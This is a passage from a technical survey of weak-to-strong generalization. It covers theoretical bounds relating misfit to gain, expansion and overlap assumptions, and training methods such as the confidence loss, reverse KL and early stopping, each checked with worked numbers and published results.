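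They also suggest using the inequality to choose between supervisors by training one student per supervisor and picking the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. They tested this on three molecular datasets, with eight small supervisors and one larger pretrained student model. On Lipop, which measures how readily molecules dissolve in fats, the rule picked the best student, but that student's error was 1.07, above its supposed upper limit of 0.90. The other seven students also exceeded their limits. On ESOL, which measures solubility, the rule again picked the best student, but the limit was −0.89, and a squared error can't be negative. On FreeSolv, it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when another had reached 3.84.

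The ranking was thus more useful than the limit, though it's unclear whether the misfit contributed much to it. Choosing the largest supervisor would have given the same choice on Lipop and ESOL, and a student with an error of 4.78 on FreeSolv. The rule also requires the supervisor's error, and anyone with enough correct answers to measure that error could use them to test the students directly. A misfit greater than the supervisor's error still means that one of the theorem's assumptions is false or the measurements are off.

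### From squared error to classification

Most weak-to-strong experiments use classification, where the loss is cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the inequality to a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each member of the family starts from a convex curve and measures how far the curve at one point lies above the tangent drawn at another. The curve *x*² gives the squared difference. Another curve gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities:

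KL(*p*‖*q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

A model's cross-entropy against the truth equals its KL divergence from the truth plus a constant that depends only on the task. KL, like all Bregman divergences, satisfies a version of the triangle inequality used above, so by the same argument the student's cross-entropy is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit, here KL(student‖supervisor).

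The order matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. If the student gives one of two possible answers a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor gives it 0.9, KL(student‖supervisor) is 0.154, while KL(supervisor‖student) is 0.116. The guarantee covers only students trained to minimize the first quantity, whereas ordinary training minimizes the second.

The inequality also requires the set of possible students to be convex, but averaging the probabilities from two logistic regressions doesn't generally give another logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore build the student's output layer as a weighted average of *k* logistic classifiers, and prove the inequality with an extra error term of order √(*c*/*k*) for *c* classes. With *k* = 100, √(*c*/*k*) is 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and the error term is this value multiplied by an unknown constant.

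They tested this on four language datasets, with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor and its three larger versions as students. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss, as predicted. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, although the theorem guarantees that it is at least as large, apart from the penalty. This is probably again because the truth lay outside the class, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. When they replaced the true test labels with the predictions of the best strong model, the gain matched the misfit much more closely. That supports their explanation, but an overseer without correct labels has no such model for comparison. The guarantee also concerns loss, not accuracy, so a student could lower its loss by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without getting any more of them right.

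Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit in the other direction. They write *m* for KL(supervisor‖student), the order that ordinary training does minimize, and measure errors as KL divergence from the truth. The student's error then satisfies

supervisor's error − *C*√*m* ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + *C*√*m*,

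where *C* is a positive constant. The upper and lower limits come from the same fact, that two models with similar outputs must have similar errors. The lower limit means that the gain can't exceed *C*√*m*, while training on weak labels pushes *m* down. Fitting the labels ever more closely therefore removes the room for improvement. Since the theorem doesn't give a value for *C*, it can't tell us how much improvement is possible in a particular experiment.

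Yao and colleagues prove a similar result for calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 2, the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most 2√(1 − e<sup>−*m*</sup>). A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has the same calibration error as the supervisor. But for *m* = 0.01 the bound is about 0.20, so even a close imitator could be noticeably better or worse calibrated.

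They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on predicting which of two replies people had preferred as more harmless, with 4,000 examples for each stage. Better supervisors led to more accurate students. The students' calibration error first fell and then rose again as the supervisors got larger. This is compatible with the bound, but the bound is loose enough to be compatible with many other patterns too. (For regression, the paper also recovers the guarantee that the gain is at least the misfit, using a KL measure and an added assumption about the models' confidence.)

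### Which features the two models share

The linear case suggests that a student benefits from lacking the features behind its supervisor's mistakes. For example, a supervisor might tend to label long film reviews as favourable. If the student's features don't encode length or anything correlated with it, the resulting errors act as random noise in its training and average out. If they do encode length, the student can learn the supervisor's bias along with the task.

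With finite data, the student also picks up by chance some of the errors it can't express. If these errors behave like random noise, a linear student with *p* independent features and *n* labels absorbs roughly a fraction *p*/*n* of them. In the earlier example, a student with 100 features and 2,000 labels would keep about 5% of the misfit of 0.12, raising its error from 0.18 to about 0.186. With only 200 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.24, so half of the reduction from 0.30 to 0.18 would be lost. The approximation gets worse as *n* approaches *p*, however. A student that needs few features for the task therefore gains more from the same labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* analyses weak-to-strong gains through intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions that a model's features use for a task.

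On this account, a slightly less accurate supervisor may produce a better student than the most accurate one if its mistakes come from features the student doesn't share. Comparing the two models' features on unlabelled data can show how much they overlap, but not whether the supervisor's mistakes come from the shared features.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a student starts without useful features. In the paper's model, the student has to find the single direction, in a space of *d* dimensions, that determines the correct answer. A random starting direction has a correlation of only about 1/√*d* with the right one. For *d* = 10,000 this is 0.01, or an angle of about 89.4°. The paper adapts an earlier result showing that, for functions whose outputs carry little information about the direction,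 a student with this start makes essentially no progress if the number of examples is proportional to *d*, even with correct labels. Such a student therefore ends up worse than any supervisor whose direction has some fixed positive correlation with the right one.

Pretraining can supply a better start. Let *r* be the student's distance from the right direction, μ a measure of how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards it, and φ a limit on how much the weak labels can distort the average gradient. Within a region around the truth, the pull on the student is at least

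μ*r*² − φ*r*,

which is positive as long as *r* is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.05, for instance, the gradient leads towards the truth until the student is about 3° away. Past that point the supervisor's bias can outweigh the signal, and collecting more labels doesn't help. This is a limit on what the theorem guarantees, and a particular student might still get closer.

The region in which the pull provably works is tiny, between 0.6° and 6.1° around the truth for the three activation functions the researchers calculated. In their simulations it extended to about 50°. The theory therefore explains why pretraining could be necessary, but nobody can use these angles to calculate whether a given language model has had enough of it. (The researchers approached that question separately, by running weak-to-strong training on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints.)

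### When correctly labelled neighbours outvote a wrong label

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make an assumption about the data instead of requiring a convex class. Their supervisor labels some examples and may abstain on others. They use "pseudolabel correction" to mean that the student is more accurate than the supervisor's labels on the labeled examples, and "coverage expansion" to mean that the student does well on the rest.

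Every example has a neighbourhood, a set of similar examples such as its paraphrases. A student is robust at an example if it gives all the neighbours the same answer as the example itself. For instance, a favourable review and four paraphrases of it might all be neighbours of one another. If the supervisor labels four of the five "favourable" and one "unfavourable", a student that is robust on this group still has to give all five the same answer. Answering "favourable" contradicts only one label, while answering "unfavourable" contradicts four, so training pushes the student towards "favourable" and corrects the supervisor's mistake. A student that wasn't robust could fit the labels better by copying all five, including the wrong one.

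Now suppose the supervisor misreads all five paraphrases of a review because each one phrases praise as a negation. The wrong labels have no correctly labelled neighbours, so a robust student repeats the mistake on all five. The student's ability to correct the supervisor depends on neighbouring examples having a mix of right and wrong labels.

Lang and colleagues call this mixing expansion. It concerns the covered examples of one true class, some labelled correctly and some wrongly. Whenever some possible student is both right and robust on a set of the correctly labelled examples, and that set makes up a share *u* of them greater than a threshold *q*, the set's neighbours must make up more than *cu* of the wrongly labelled examples. Wrong labels are well mixed with right ones when *c* is near 1 and separate from them when it is near 0.

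Let α be the supervisor's error rate in this class, which must be below one half, *D* the share of examples on which the student disagrees with the weak labels, and ρ the share on which it isn't robust. The theorem requires *q* < ¾(1 − 2α). It also requires that the examples where the student disagrees or isn't robust make up at most (1 − α + 3*c*α)/4 of the total. Then

student's error ≤ *D* + α(1 − 1.5*c*) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α).

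If all the reviews come in groups of five with one wrong label each, then α = 0.2 and *c* is practically 1. A robust student that answers everything correctly disagrees with 20% of the labels, so its guaranteed error is 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1.5) = 0.10. That is half the supervisor's error rate, though still far from the student's actual error of zero. A tighter version replaces *c* with *c*′ = *c*/(1 − α + *c*α) and gives

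student's error ≤ [*D* − α(2*c*′ − 1) + 2*c*′αρ] / (1 − 2*c*′α),

provided that the student disagrees or isn't robust on at most 1 − *q* − α of the examples. For the groups of five, this limit is zero.

For examples without a label, Lang and colleagues need expansion in two directions. Sets of uncovered examples on which a student is robustly wrong must have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and sets on which it is robustly right must have enough wrongly labelled ones. If ρ<sub>T</sub> is the share of uncovered examples on which the student isn't robust, and *D* + ρ<sub>T</sub> < *c*(1 − *q* − α), then

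error on uncovered examples ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) ρ<sub>T</sub> + max(*q*, (*D* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α))).

The term *D* − *c*α appears because a student with the right answers should disagree with the weak labels about as often as those labels are wrong. Disagreement beyond that suggests the student is making mistakes. With α = 0.2, *c* = 1, *D* = 0.26, a very small *q* and a fully robust student, the limit is 0.06/0.6, or 10%.

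Perfect robustness is hard for a neural network to achieve, so the researchers also prove versions of their results for students that are only robust on average. If a student gives different answers on 2% of random pairs of neighbours, then at most 10% of examples can get a different answer from more than 20% of their neighbours. But these versions require expansion to hold even after removing the least important links between neighbours.

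They tested the theory on film reviews with a simple supervisor. It labelled a review favourable if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", unfavourable if the reverse was true, and otherwise abstained. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. Their student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text, and it couldn't reproduce the rule. The table shows the results on the reviews that the supervisor labelled, with the largest errors from five training runs.

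| True class | Supervisor's error (α) | Measured expansion (*c*) | Student's disagreement (*D*) | Predicted upper limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Favourable | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly identified in which of the two classes the student corrected its supervisor. On unlabelled reviews, the student's error was 16% for unfavourable reviews and 29% for favourable ones, below the predicted limits of 37% and 33%.

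This is encouraging, but it comes from a single dataset and supervisor. The limits for covered reviews match the tighter formula with ρ set to zero, so they appear to assume a perfectly robust student. Measuring *c* exactly would require finding the worst of an enormous number of sets. Lang and colleagues instead retrained the student on many random samples and took the lowest value they found, which can miss the worst set and make the prediction too optimistic. They present this as a test of whether the assumptions are realistic, not as a training tool.

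### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

A student may also be able to correct its supervisor's mistakes when a single example contains both a pattern the supervisor can handle and one it can't. According to Mulgund and Pabbaraju's summary, Shin and colleagues propose that examples with both easy and hard patterns are the most effective at producing weak-to-strong generalization. Overlap density is the share of such examples in the data.

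The supervisor described earlier understands plain praise but misreads praise phrased as a negation. It correctly labels the review "A wonderful film with never a dull moment" as positive because it recognizes "wonderful". From this label, the student can learn that "never a dull moment" is also favourable. It can then apply this to reviews whose only praise is that phrase, which the supervisor gets wrong.

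Suppose 300 reviews contain both plain and negated praise, and 100 contain only the negated phrase. The negated phrase then appears with 300 correct labels and 100 wrong ones. A student that learns a single meaning for the phrase will choose "favourable". If the numbers were reversed, it would choose "unfavourable". In either case, a sufficiently flexible student could instead learn the supervisor's actual rule, by treating the phrase differently when no plain praise accompanies it. Overlap therefore helps the student learn the right meaning but doesn't guarantee that it will. One application is to select training examples for their overlap.

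### Bringing out a feature from pretraining

Many of these theories treat the student's features as fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse how repeated gradient steps can bring out a feature that the student has only partly learned. They study a reward model in which the true reward is a sum of functions, one for each task, each depending on a single direction in *d*-dimensional space. The pretrained student encodes a smaller subspace containing each direction, but not the direction itself. The supervisor is a small two-layer network that has already learned one task, and the student is a larger one with a separate group of neurons for each task.

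The student generates its own training inputs, nearly all of them from the target task's subspace, and the supervisor scores them. The algorithm clips each score *z* to a narrow range and replaces it with *z*e<sup>*z*</sup>, which makes the target direction easier to detect. If the subspace has *s* dimensions, about *s*<sup>3/2</sup> training steps, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to align a fixed fraction of the target neurons with the right direction. The remaining alignment error is on the order of 1/√*s*.

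The number of steps the student needs doesn't depend on *d*. For *d* = 10,000 and *s* = 100, it is on the order of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one case covered by the theory, the corresponding bound for training the supervisor is about 10 billion examples. The student learns much faster because it can train on inputs chosen from the right subspace and labeled by a supervisor that has already learned the task.

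But this proof doesn't show that the student beats its supervisor on the target task. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error the student can reach is no lower than the largest of three quantities: the gap between the supervisor's scores and the true reward, the gap between the supervisor's neurons and the right direction, and the share of training inputs from other tasks. The first two are the supervisor's own errors. The student's advantage over its supervisor is that it acquires the target skill and keeps the others.

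Awano and Suzuki prove that the neurons for other tasks keep most of their alignment if they initially overlap little with the target subspace and if those tasks have many more neurons than the target task, relative to their weight in the reward. They also prove that standard supervised fine-tuning makes the student forget other tasks whose directions are similar to the target's. Their version of standard fine-tuning uses correct labels, but it also draws inputs from the whole space and leaves out the transformation of the scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weak labels. Correct labels on the same selected inputs might preserve the other skills just as well. The supporting experiments use only synthetic data.

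### What can be measured without correct labels

Someone applying these theories to a new task has unlabelled examples and two models but may have few or no correct answers, which leaves important gaps in every prediction.

| Quantity | Measurable without correct labels? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit, or the rate of disagreement | Yes, on new unlabelled examples | Whether the student or the supervisor is right |
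| Supervisor's error | No | Correct answers for a sample |
| Best possible error in the student's class (ε) | No | A strong model trained on correct labels |
| Overlap between the models' features | Yes, from their activations | Which features cause the supervisor's mistakes |
| Student's robustness | Yes, with paraphrases or other neighbours | Confirmation that neighbours share the same true answer |
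| Expansion | No | Which weak labels are wrong |
| Overlap density | Only through a stand-in, such as the supervisor's confidence | Which patterns the supervisor really understands |
| How well pretraining prepared the student for the task | No | The right direction, or correct answers to test against |

The measurable quantities are more useful for ruling out a gain than for predicting one. If student and supervisor disagree on 1% of yes-or-no questions, the student can be at most one point more accurate, whatever its features are. If they disagree on 10%, the student could be anywhere from ten points more accurate to ten points less accurate.

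Having an expert check a small number of the questions on which the models disagree narrows this range considerably. Suppose the two disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 questions, and an expert checks 100 of these at random and finds the student right on 65. The estimated gain is 10% × (0.65 − 0.35), or 3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points. A random sample of 100 from the whole set would include only about ten disagreements, too few to tell which model is better. This method works only if someone can judge which model is right. When no available expert can, the disagreement rate still limits how much better or worse the student can be, but predicting which model is better depends on assumptions that nobody can check on the task itself.

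## Choosing the training loss and the stopping point

Naive fine-tuning pushes the student towards the weak label on every example, whether the label is right or wrong. A different loss can weaken that push when the student is confident in another answer, and early stopping can keep the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes. Both remedies have settings to tune, and an overseer may have no correct labels to tune them with.

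### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues got their best results on the language tasks by adding a term that rewards the student for holding to its own predictions. Take a yes-or-no question, and let *w* be the probability of "yes" in the weak label and *f* the student's own probability. The method first hardens the student's prediction into a plain answer *h*, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The student then trains with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the target

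(1 − α)*w* + α*h*,

where α is the weight of the student's own answer. Naive fine-tuning is the case α = 0.

Suppose the weak label is 0.3, the student's probability is 0.8, and α is 0.75. The student's hardened answer is 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Cross-entropy moves the student's logit (the raw score that is converted into a probability) in proportion to the gap between prediction and target. Here the target is only 0.025 above the prediction, so the student barely changes. Under naive fine-tuning, the target would be 0.3, which is 0.5 below the prediction, so the student would move down much more strongly. If the weak label had been 0.9 instead, the target would have been 0.975, which is 0.175 above the prediction. Weak labels therefore strengthen the student's answer when they agree with it and have little effect when they contradict it.

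Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for hardening separately for each batch of training examples, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as "yes". If the prediction of 0.8 were in the lower half of its batch, *h* would be 0 and the target only 0.075. This guards against a student that leans towards "yes" on every example, because a fixed cutoff would harden all of its predictions to "yes" and training on those targets would reinforce the lean. The moving cutoff made little difference for most models and datasets, but it helped significantly in a few settings.

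The weight α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The warm-up matters because a weak label can put the target on the opposite side of 0.5 from the student's hardened answer only while α is below 0.5. With a maximum of 0.75, α passes that point after about 13% of training, and from then on even the most confident weak label can't produce a target that contradicts the student. The labels still have some influence, since they determine which answers get a strong push and all the examples update the same model parameters. But they matter most at the start, when the student learns from them which task to perform.

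This loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap and repeated fewer of its supervisor's errors. Smaller students did slightly worse than with naive fine-tuning. The loss also helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. These results fit the method, which amplifies whatever answers the student favours after the warm-up and so should help only if those answers are already better than the weak labels.

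### What the confidence loss assumes

Setting the cutoff at half the batch assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes". This was true for Burns and colleagues, who had balanced their datasets. But if a safety classifier is trained on messages of which 10% are harmful, a batch of 32 contains about three harmful messages. The cutoff would mark 16 as harmful, and the student would train towards at least 13 wrong answers. Burns and colleagues say that the share marked "yes" should then come from the supervisor's predictions. However, a supervisor that flags only half of the harmful messages would set the share at about 5% and teach the student to overlook the rest. In their early experiments, related losses that simply reward confident predictions gave negative results on highly imbalanced data and when used without the rebalancing.

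The moving cutoff is practical only for tasks with few classes. Burns and colleagues tried an alternative that might also suit free text. Its target is proportional to the product of the weak model's and the student's probabilities. If the probability of "yes" is 0.3 for the weak model and 0.8 for the student, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", which gives a target of 0.24/0.38, or 0.63, for "yes". This product loss doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. In preliminary experiments, it beat naive fine-tuning on two language tasks but did poorly compared with the main confidence loss.

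Another drawback is that once α has reached 0.75, the student is no longer trained to give probabilities near 0.5, because every target is either at least 0.75 or at most 0.25. It is therefore worth checking the student's calibration before using its probabilities to pick out uncertain cases for a human reviewer.

### Regularizers that did not help

Burns and colleagues also tried many standard ways of keeping a model from fitting its labels too closely. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts fine-tuning to a small, simple change in each layer. None of them significantly improved on naive fine-tuning. Neither did training only the output layer before the rest of the network, averaging the weights during training, rewarding the student for giving the same answer to a rephrased question,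 or using generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed for noisy labels. These experiments were preliminary, and the researchers note that they didn't fully tune each method.

Regularizers like these make it harder to fit any label, right or wrong, which may be why they failed. One experiment gives some support to this explanation. When the researchers added random noise to the weak labels, the students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but didn't become more accurate. Burns and colleagues add that their large students were already surprisingly bad at imitating small supervisors. Regularization may matter more for a student that can easily copy its supervisor, as a very capable model might be able to copy a human.

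### Reversing the loss

Ordinary training minimizes KL(supervisor‖student), but Mulgund and Pabbaraju's guarantee of a gain applies to students that minimize the reverse KL, KL(student‖supervisor). Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved a similar guarantee in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* and tried the reverse loss on language models.

On a single yes-or-no example, both versions are smallest when the student's probability equals the weak label. What differs is how hard they push the student on the way there. Let *z* be the logit of the student's probability, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), and *z*<sub>w</sub> the logit of the weak label. The downward push on *z* is

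*f* − *w* for the ordinary loss, and

*f*(1 − *f*)(*z* − *z*<sub>w</sub>) for the reverse KL.

When the weak label is 0.3 and the student is at 0.5, the ordinary loss and the reverse KL push the student almost equally, at 0.20 and 0.21. The pushes are 0.50 and 0.36 when the student is at 0.8, and 0.69 and 0.05 when it is at 0.99. The reverse KL therefore has little effect on a very confident student, whether the student is right or wrong. The confidence loss behaves similarly, but it needs a cutoff and an assumption about class balance.

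Yao and colleagues explain the advantage differently. When a question has many possible answers, the ordinary loss makes the student spread its probability over every answer the supervisor gives some probability. The reverse loss lets the student concentrate on the supervisor's most likely answer and ignore the less likely ones, where the supervisor is least reliable. This argument is convincing for tasks with many answers, but their experiments used pairs of replies, so there were only two possible answers. The weaker push on confident students probably explains those results better.

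The reverse cross-entropy equals the reverse KL plus the entropy of the student's prediction, a measure of how evenly the student spreads its probability. Minimizing this loss therefore also pushes the student towards confident predictions. Its downward push is −*f*(1 − *f*)*z*<sub>w</sub>, which is zero for a weak label of 0.5. Such a label has no effect on the student, whereas the ordinary loss would pull a student's prediction of 0.8 back towards 0.5. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, reach the same conclusion about unsure supervisors. Their theory also suggests that students with low-entropy predictions are more likely to beat their supervisors, and they report that combining reverse and ordinary cross-entropy consistently improved the students. A drawback of reverse cross-entropy is that even a weak label of 0.51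 pushes the student all the way to certainty, though only gently.

Both reverse losses need soft labels, because a hard label gives one of the answers a probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite. Anyone with hard labels has to soften them first.

In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2 and two sets of human preferences, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness. They trained each student for a single pass through 4,000 weakly labelled examples and repeated every run with three seeds. Reverse KL produced a more accurate student than ordinary KL in all 12 combinations of models and data, and reverse cross-entropy did at least as well as ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. Because the combinations share the same few models and two datasets, they are weaker evidence than 12 independent wins would be. On the harmlessness data, the confidence loss gave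 a modest improvement, and a version built on reverse cross-entropy did better still. Yao and colleagues caution that they tested only small models, and that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

### How the losses compare on a larger student

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compares the losses with Qwen-14B as the student and GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and common-sense reading (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracies in per cent. The Jensen–Shannon loss compares the student's and the supervisor's predictions with the average of the two.

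| Supervisor and task | Supervisor | Naive | Confidence | Product | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 61.0 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 93.4 |
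| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 83.3 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 89.7 |

Averaged over the six rows, each of the four alternatives beats naive fine-tuning by only about one point. They differ more in how much their results vary. The confidence loss gains 4.3 points on SciQ with GPT-2's labels but loses 3.7 on BoolQ, where the student ends up below its supervisor. The reverse KL never gains more than about two points, but it beats naive fine-tuning in every row. (An adaptive version of the confidence loss, designed for images, did worse than naive fine-tuning in four of the six.)

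The confidence loss's failure on BoolQ with GPT-2 labels seems consistent with how the loss works. Naive fine-tuning brought the student only one point above its supervisor, so the student probably had few good answers of its own to keep. With Qwen-1.8B's better labels, the same loss helped on BoolQ. The researchers who ran these comparisons were promoting their own method and had less reason to get the best out of the alternatives. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise. None of these gains comes close to the jump from 25% to 80% in the 2023 experiments, where the gap between supervisor and student was much wider.

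### Overfitting within a single pass

A weak-to-strong student can get worse during its first pass through the training data. The supervisor's labels contain the same kinds of mistakes throughout, so the student can learn to imitate them without seeing any example twice. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, which tends to take several passes.

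Burns and colleagues tracked students' accuracy during training on the reward-modelling data. When supervisor and student were close in size, accuracy typically rose until the end. When they differed more in size, it often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first pass. To measure the effect of this decline, the researchers "cheated" by using the correct labels to stop each run at its best point, which typically raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. When they combined this with extra training on the text of the conversations, students recovered about 30% to 40% of the performance gap, compared with the usual 10%.

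On the language tasks, choosing the stopping point with the correct labels gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than choosing it with the weak labels. Using the weak labels, which is the legitimate method, thus seems to capture only about a third of the possible gain. For wide gaps between supervisor and student, the correct labels gave a PGR 15 points higher than the weak ones with naive fine-tuning, but only about 5 points higher with the confidence loss. This is a practical reason to use the confidence loss, since a badly chosen stopping point then lowers PGR less.

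These figures are probably a little too high. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, the best score in a run is partly luck because it is the highest of many noisy measurements. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 10 points apart, overstating the best accuracy by half a point adds 5 points to the PGR. However, luck can't explain why accuracy keeps falling as training continues.

Later work has found similar patterns. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report significant overfitting to wrong labels in experiments on mathematics problems. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of weak-to-strong training with abundant data and proves that a student stopped early enough fits all the correctly labelled training examples. In simulations, the student's accuracy often fell after this phase and levelled off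 near or below the supervisor's. This resembles the film-review student, which can learn the general rule before it picks up the supervisor's exception. Early stopping isn't always necessary, though, because in the paper's setting, with a finite training set, a student can beat its supervisor without it.

### Choosing settings without correct answers

Researchers in domain generalization, who train models on some kinds of data and test them on another, also lack a validation set that matches the test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that choosing the settings is a learning problem, and that a method is incomplete without a strategy for choosing them. By that standard, a new loss isn't yet a method an overseer could use if researchers chose its settings with correct labels.

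The most obvious substitute is a validation set with weak labels. It shows when training has failed outright or when the student is memorizing individual examples, but it measures how well the student imitates its supervisor. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that copies it perfectly scores 100% on this set, while a student that answers every question correctly scores 70%. Weak labels are especially misleading for choosing between losses. The confidence loss lowered the student's agreement with the supervisor, in a few of its most successful cases to below the student's true accuracy. Selecting a loss by weak labels would therefore tend to favour naive fine-tuning over the confidence loss.

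Another option is to tune the method where correct answers are available, on smaller models or other tasks, and then transfer the settings. Burns and colleagues did this for their largest model and most of their datasets. However, the best settings may differ between the trial and the real task. In their experiments, close pairs of models usually did best when training ran to the end, while distant pairs needed to stop early, so a stopping rule developed on close pairs would train distant ones for too long. The best settings can vary as much between tasks as between model sizes. Comparing losses on SciQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor would lead someone to choose the confidence loss and then lose almost four points on BoolQ. A trial is more informative if it matches the real task in the supervisor's approximate accuracy, the distance between the two models and the balance of the classes.

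The rate of disagreement between student and supervisor is also easy to measure. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, a perfect student should disagree with it on 30% of the questions, which suggests stopping training at about that level. But the rate doesn't show which of the two is right, so a student could also reach that level by making new mistakes. The misfit rule that Charikar and colleagues propose for choosing a supervisor has a similar weakness. Its first choice on the ESOL solubility data was right, but it ranked the supervisor whose student had the largest error, 3.44, three places above the last-ranked supervisor, whose student had an error of 1.63.

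Consistency checks don't use the weak labels at all. Wen and colleagues describe one for preference data, which presents the same two replies in both orders. Let *p* be the student's probability that the first reply is better, and *q* the same probability after the replies have swapped places. A consistent student has *q* = 1 − *p*. The score for each example is

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|,

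which is high when the student is both consistent and confident. A student with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 scores 0.8. One that simply prefers whichever reply comes first, with 0.9 in both orders, scores 0.16. The check therefore exposes a bias towards position, but a student that always prefers the longer reply would pass it perfectly. A training method that used this score as one of its ingredients reached a PGR of 0.93. It combined the score with several other techniques, so the result doesn't show how well the score would work for choosing a stopping point.

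Researchers have also tried to choose the stopping point without a validation set, as the title of *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) indicates. Any stopping rule developed for random label errors would need a new test on weak labels, because a student learning its supervisor's systematic mistakes can look just like one learning the task.

If experts can judge even a few dozen answers, their time is best spent comparing two or three candidate students on questions where those students disagree. A choice among hundreds of training checkpoints based on the same answers would depend mostly on luck.

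### How tuning on the test score inflates results

If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and the PGR of each run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best run will on average score about 9 points above its true value. Comparing that run with a single run of naive fine-tuning would make a method that is no better than naive fine-tuning appear to gain about 9 points. Choosing each run's best checkpoint by its test score inflates the result further.

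Giving the baseline the same number of attempts removes part of this bias, but both scores remain too high until someone tests the chosen settings on new data. Wen and colleagues admit that their test set was effectively a validation set for their AI agents. One of the resulting methods had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data. On a production model, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Tuning to the test set may explain only part of this weaker result, because the model and the data had also changed, and the researchers suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from the larger model.

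A study of a new loss can reveal such problems by reporting two results for every method, one with the settings and stopping point chosen using correct labels and one with them chosen by a rule that uses no correct labels. Burns and colleagues did this for the stopping point on the language tasks and found that results were about 10 points lower without correct labels.

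## Selecting and correcting the supervisor's labels

Changing the loss can reduce the effect of a wrong label, but the label stays in the training data. Researchers have also tried to improve the data by dropping doubtful labels, giving them less weight, having the student correct them, or replacing them with the student's own answers. All of these methods need some sign of which labels are wrong. Without correct answers, that sign has to come from the supervisor's confidence, the student's knowledge, or how the examples relate to each other.

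### Dropping doubtful labels

Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. In both language tasks and chess, this helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but not once they reached 70% to 80%, even though the supervisors were typically well calibrated and so their confident labels were more accurate.

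Simple arithmetic partly explains these results. If label errors are random, a student needs roughly 1/(2*a* − 1)² times as many labels of accuracy *a* as it would need correct ones. By this rule, 10,000 labels with 60% accuracy are equivalent to about 400 correct labels, so keeping only the best 1,000 helps if they are at least 82% accurate. But 10,000 labels with 80% accuracy are equivalent to 3,600 correct ones, so keeping only 1,000 can't help, even if all of them are correct. Even when every kept label is correct, keeping 5% of the labels helps only if overall accuracy is below about 61%, and keeping 20% helps only if it is below about 72%. These thresholds fit the results well, though perhaps partly by luck, since a weak model's errors aren't random.

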